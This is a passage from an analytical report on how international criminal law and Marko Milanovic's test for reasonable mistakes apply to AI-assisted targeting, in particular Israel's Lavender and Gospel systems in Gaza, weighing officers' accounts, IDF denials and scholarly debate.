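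In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that judges adapt the doctrine by recognising AI systems as "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". They offer this as an alternative to strict liability, which would not require a guilty mind. Their approach would cover commanders who let a dangerous system run. But a program has no intent in the legal sense, so a court would have to find a crime with a guilty commander and no guilty perpetrator. Judges bound by Article 22 are unlikely to make that change. If states want commanders to answer for reckless use of AI, creating a specific offence would be clearer.

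Coco's *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* instead examines the existing categories of liability, including perpetration, instigation, assistance and superior responsibility. One of these is committing a crime "through another person". Software is not a person, so an officer who uses software to carry out a crime is more naturally classed as a direct perpetrator.

### Developers and suppliers

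Companies build and maintain much of the software, so people who never saw a target list might be prosecuted. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) examines whether the providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so the defendant would have to be an executive or engineer rather than the company.

Article 25 covers anyone who assists a crime, including by "providing the means for its commission", but only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. That purpose is hard to show for commercial suppliers, who normally want to be paid and may be indifferent to the crime. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda generally required only that the helper knew their assistance would contribute to the crime. A separate part of Article 25 covers contributions to a group with a shared criminal purpose,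 where knowing the group's intention can be enough.

All of these routes require somebody else to have committed a crime. If the officers who attacked the school made an honest mistake, a software engineer cannot be their accomplice, even if the engineering was careless. The supplier faces more legal risk when the customer's crimes are deliberate and well documented. An engineer who keeps tuning a system after learning that the army uses it to pick out civilians could hardly claim ignorance.

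Suppliers also affect what their customers know. Lawfare argues that Anthropic publicly warned that its technology was not fit for purpose and was publicly punished for it. Such a warning helps the supplier because it suggests that the company did not want the harm, but it makes things worse for an officer who received it and relied on the system anyway. Lawfare mainly criticizes the Pentagon, which had scrapped practices meant to reduce civilian harm, and argues that private companies should not have to guard against the military's misuse of AI.

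Milanovic's official work comes closest to this subject in the ICC Prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The Prosecutor's office published a draft in March 2025 and the final version that December. According to *Marko Milanović (professor)*, a copy of a Wikipedia biography, he led the drafting of the first version. He outlined the policy at a public forum in June 2025. The panel discussed the difficulty of attributing sophisticated cyber operations and the idea of beginning with smaller, less complex cases, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #35 Addressing International Crimes Enabled by Cyber Operations*.

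The policy covers cyber-enabled crime, which only partly overlaps with military AI. It applies more obviously to a hacker who disables a hospital's power supply than to an analyst who approves a bad target. It also represents the position of the Prosecutor's office, not Milanovic's personal views. The policy cannot lower the mental element or create new forms of complicity, since only the statute and the judges who interpret it determine those.

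### States that help

A state can also be complicit in another state's unlawful act. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which reflects customary law, makes a state responsible if it helps commit the act while knowing the circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether it must also intend to help with the violation.

The Lieber Institute's *The Complicity of Iran in Russia’s Aggression and War Crimes in Ukraine* applies the rule to Iranian drones. It argues that Iranian officials must have known that Russia would use them unlawfully, because Russia's pattern of attacks on civilians was already documented and public. The same reasoning could apply to a state that supplies targeting software or data.

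Milanovic's fellowship on intelligence sharing in multinational operations dealt with this sort of relationship. An ally might send a file that describes a compound as a barracks and notes that the imagery is nine years old. If the recipient's software imports the description without the note and a missile hits a school, the ally is probably not complicit, because it gave a warning and had no reason to expect the warning to disappear. That defence is much less convincing if the ally knows the same thing has already happened several times. The ally's position under Article 16 therefore depends partly on whether it asks what happened to the intelligence it sent.

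An ally might also be complicit in the war itself. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Restraint Becomes Complicity* raises this problem for states that facilitated the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. If those attacks were an unlawful use of force, a state that knowingly helped to launch them could be responsible even if it knew nothing about the school at Minab.

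## What do his positions mean for Lavender and Gospel in Gaza?

Israel confirms that its analysts use both Lavender and Gospel in Gaza, whereas nobody has shown that software proposed the target at Minab. The dispute over Gaza is about how much checking people did before a strike. Most of the public evidence comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, and from the Israeli military's replies.

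### What the two systems suggest

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the system's recommendations included attacks on homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. One former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

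Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times found 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based target unit produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. By its own count, the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. That is nearly 430 a day, about four times the rate of the 2014 war.

Lavender suggests people as targets. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham (2024, *‘Lavender’*) that the system compares Gaza's residents with known militants and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining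 the intelligence behind each name.

A senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there with his family. The officers also described fixed allowances for civilian deaths of up to 15 or 20 for a junior member and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander.

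The 37,000 figure should be treated with caution because accounts of it differ. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, reports "at least 37,000" recommendations in the first six weeks, while B. described the figure as a peak that depended on the rating required to count as a Hamas operative. He said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. When it used a broader definition of an operative, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

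### What Israel denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published its fullest explanation of the two systems in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF denies that either system selects targets autonomously, and denies using either to strike targets unlawfully. It describes Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says neither may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF also says it assesses expected civilian harm separately for every strike, which contradicts the account of fixed allowances.

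The IDF went further in its reply to the *Guardian*, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. In footage that Abraham obtained, the lecturer described software that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that officers rank the results and set a threshold. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the decisions. But the army evidently had roughly the kind of system it told the *Guardian* it did not use.

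The two accounts of human review are easier to reconcile. The army mainly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be true if units ignored the written rules. But the officers also say the army approved the shortcut, which contradicts the army's account.

Outsiders have little evidence to work with, and Andersin calls the reports difficult to verify. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, shows how the evidence changed one analyst's view. The analyst had first argued that Gospel played a limited role in targeting, but concluded after the Lavender reports that the army's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy.

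### Milanovic's own work on Gaza

Milanovic has no known post, article or interview devoted to Lavender or Gospel. The programme for a March 2026 conference, published by the European Society of International Law (ESIL, 2026), lists his talk "Do We Need New International Criminal Law for AI?", but his answer isn't clear from the title.

His writing on the war has mostly dealt with other legal questions. In November 2023 he examined whether Israel could invoke a right of self-defence, and in 2024 he covered the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on the occupation. He later wrote about genocide and the recognition of Palestine. In his most relevant post on targeting, from September 2024, he asked whether Israel's attacks on Hezbollah in Lebanon with exploding pagers and walkie-talkies were indiscriminate. Those attacks also struck many people because of their presumed membership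 of a group, but they involved no system like Lavender.

Milanovic was one of two academics who advised the ICC Prosecutor's six-member panel. In May 2024 the panel supported the Prosecutor's applications for warrants against three Hamas leaders and against Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, then Israel's prime minister and defence minister. The case against the two Israelis centred on starvation as a method of warfare. The panel's published report mentions attacks on aid workers and on civilians seeking aid, but does not examine AI or how the Israeli army chose targets for its bombing campaign.

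The judges issued warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant that November. On the charge of directing attacks against civilians, they said the Prosecutor's material supported findings on only two incidents. Bo (2024), in *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants*, connected the warrants with criminal responsibility for AI-enabled war crimes. The panel had not made that connection, so its report is not evidence of what Milanovic thinks about Lavender.

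We can only infer how Milanovic's views apply to Lavender and Gospel. The best basis for doing so is his test for mistakes, under which a state breaches international humanitarian law if its forces attack civilians because of an honest but unreasonable error.

### What the error rate shows

The reported facts do not support the conclusion that the army unlawfully attacked 3,700 civilians (ten per cent of 37,000) because of Lavender.

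The 37,000 were potential targets, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. The error rate comes from one sample, taken early in the war. If the sample contained 400 names, chance alone could put the true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. The rate would also have changed with the threshold, because a list that includes people with lower ratings will normally contain a larger share of mistakes.

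The sample check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than being a fighter. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a ministry clerk could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used a similarly loose definition, the true rate of legal error was higher than 10 per cent.

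Whether a name was correct also does not determine whether the attack was lawful. A strike on a civilian could be the kind of reasonable mistake that, in Milanovic's view, does not breach IHL. A strike on a real but junior fighter could be unlawful if it was likely to kill 15 of his neighbours. The 3,700 would include the civilian struck by mistake but not the neighbours.

The known error rate also creates a problem for Milanovic's test, which deals with attackers who have the facts wrong. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong has no false belief about the list, but he doesn't know which names are wrong. One can still apply the test to each strike separately by asking whether the attackers had enough reason to believe that the man they targeted was a fighter. Neither Milanovic nor Article 50 of Additional Protocol I gives a figure for how sure they must be, though Article 50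 requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

Some of the reported errors may have been mistakes of law rather than fact. If officers knew that a man worked in civil defence and thought this made him a lawful target, they were wrong about the law, and Milanovic's allowance for reasonable mistakes of fact would not apply.

### Could a 20-second check be enough?

IHL sets no minimum time for checking a target. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a name that two colleagues had spent the previous day investigating. According to the officers, though, no such investigation was required for junior suspects, and the 20 seconds were spent checking the target's sex.

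That check could not catch the error B. considered most common, because the voice on the phone would still be male. A Hamas member would give his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and the army would bomb whoever now had it. If this account is accurate, Milanovic's test points to a breach of IHL whenever such an error led to an attack on a civilian and a feasible check would have exposed it. The officer may honestly have believed the system, but the army had dropped the checks that would have made that belief reasonable.

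Under Milanovic's approach, lack of time would probably not excuse the practice, although he has not addressed the point in relation to Gaza. One of the officers defended the practice by saying that a wartime army has no time to investigate every junior militant. That defense has some force, since spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken 100 analysts 46 eight-hour days. But a suspect asleep at home was not about to fire a rocket, and the army decided how many people to pursue and how fast. It could have investigated the highest-rated suspects first and left the others alone until someone had time to check them.

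Several missing facts could change the answer. An analyst may have studied some of the suspects before the 20-second check, or a more senior officer may have rechecked their identities afterwards. The answer could also depend on which intelligence the analysts could open on their screens, what threshold applied that day and what error rate the army expected at that threshold. Abraham's sources said that officers sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had verified his location in real time. Any records, which Israel would hold, would therefore need to cover that check too.

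Much of the harm the officers described was not a mistake. Five of the sources in +972's first investigation said that the target file for a private home stated how many civilians were likely to die. An officer who approved a strike after reading that a family was at home was not mistaken about the family. The legal issue in such a case is proportionality. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior member, applied without considering each case, would be very hard to defend. Milanovic's work on mistakes does not address how many deaths would be excessive.

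### Schmitt and the critics

Michael Schmitt, who like Milanovic is a professor of public international law at Reading, has written the most prominent legal defence of the systems. In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), he argues that critics have taken the 20 seconds out of context because reviewing Lavender's output is one step in a longer process. On his account, a more senior intelligence officer evaluates the analyst's conclusion, and a planning group that includes lawyers then considers whether and how to attack. Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses the systems. His account relies on media reports, Israel's explanations, his own experience and discussions with targeting experts.

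Milanovic would probably agree that the whole targeting process matters, since his test covers the planning behind an attack. But the later stages can correct a wrong identification only if someone checks again whether the target is a fighter. Otherwise, a planning group could choose a smaller bomb, wait until the neighbours had left, and still kill the wrong person.

Schmitt's reasoning also partly supports the critics. He observes that verifying a rocket launcher can be quick, while verifying a person who is not currently fighting takes far more effort. The junior suspects whom the army bombed at home belong in the second group. He also finds it "especially troubling" that some analysts reportedly accepted the output without further assessment. If the officers' account is accurate, he and Milanovic might well reach the same conclusion about those strikes.

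Schmitt also suggests that failing to use such systems could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. Milanovic's emphasis on feasible checks supports a similar conclusion. If a database contains a report that a suspect left Hamas years ago, looking it up is an easy precaution. By this reasoning, an army would have to consult the software but would not have to accept its output.

In *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Lieber Institute, 2024), a survey of the wider debate, Klaudia Klonowska reports Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey's argument that attackers cannot take the required precautions if they have no time to study the target, whether or not they use AI. Of the critics' arguments, this is the closest to Milanovic's, because his test applies in the same way to a bad map and a bad algorithm. He would probably be more willing to accept quick decisions in an emergency, but that exception would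 do little to justify a planned strike on someone's home.

The Israeli scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan reply that AI is only the first step and that operational, legal and intelligence authorities examine each target separately. But Mimran has written elsewhere that people are more likely to accept an AI recommendation under pressure. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, doubts that anyone could make careful legal decisions at the reported pace in a traumatised and furious country. B., by contrast, saw the trauma as a reason to trust a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about grief, but the mood affected the mechanism too if commanders shouted for more targets and officers lowered the threshold to supply them.

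Andersin concentrates on facial recognition, which she thinks may be one of Lavender's inputs, although nobody has confirmed this. A face-matching program returns a probability, and raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but misses more of the people being sought. She concludes that the technology can improve identification in the right conditions, and that commanders need to understand these systems better technically and have enough time to verify the results. Milanovic's test supports her point about time, but he has not set out how much commanders need to know about a system.

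Klonowska thinks the debate has neglected the engineers. She regards two decisions as legally crucial: whose data to label "Hamas operative", and whether 90 per cent accuracy was good enough. Whoever approved those decisions could be among the people whose checks Milanovic and Shah would examine, but it is less clear whether a programmer who only carried them out would be.

Scharf and Bazzy use Gaza as the case study for their proposal on "digital subordinates". The officers' account suggests that a prosecutor might not need that concept, because people approved the use of the lists, lowered the threshold and set the number of civilians who could die. The harder problem would be intent. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes with a known error rate of 10 per cent can be practically certain that some of the targets are civilians, yet may still believe that each individual target is probably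 a fighter. Milanovic's published work on mistakes does not settle whether that commander intends to attack civilians.
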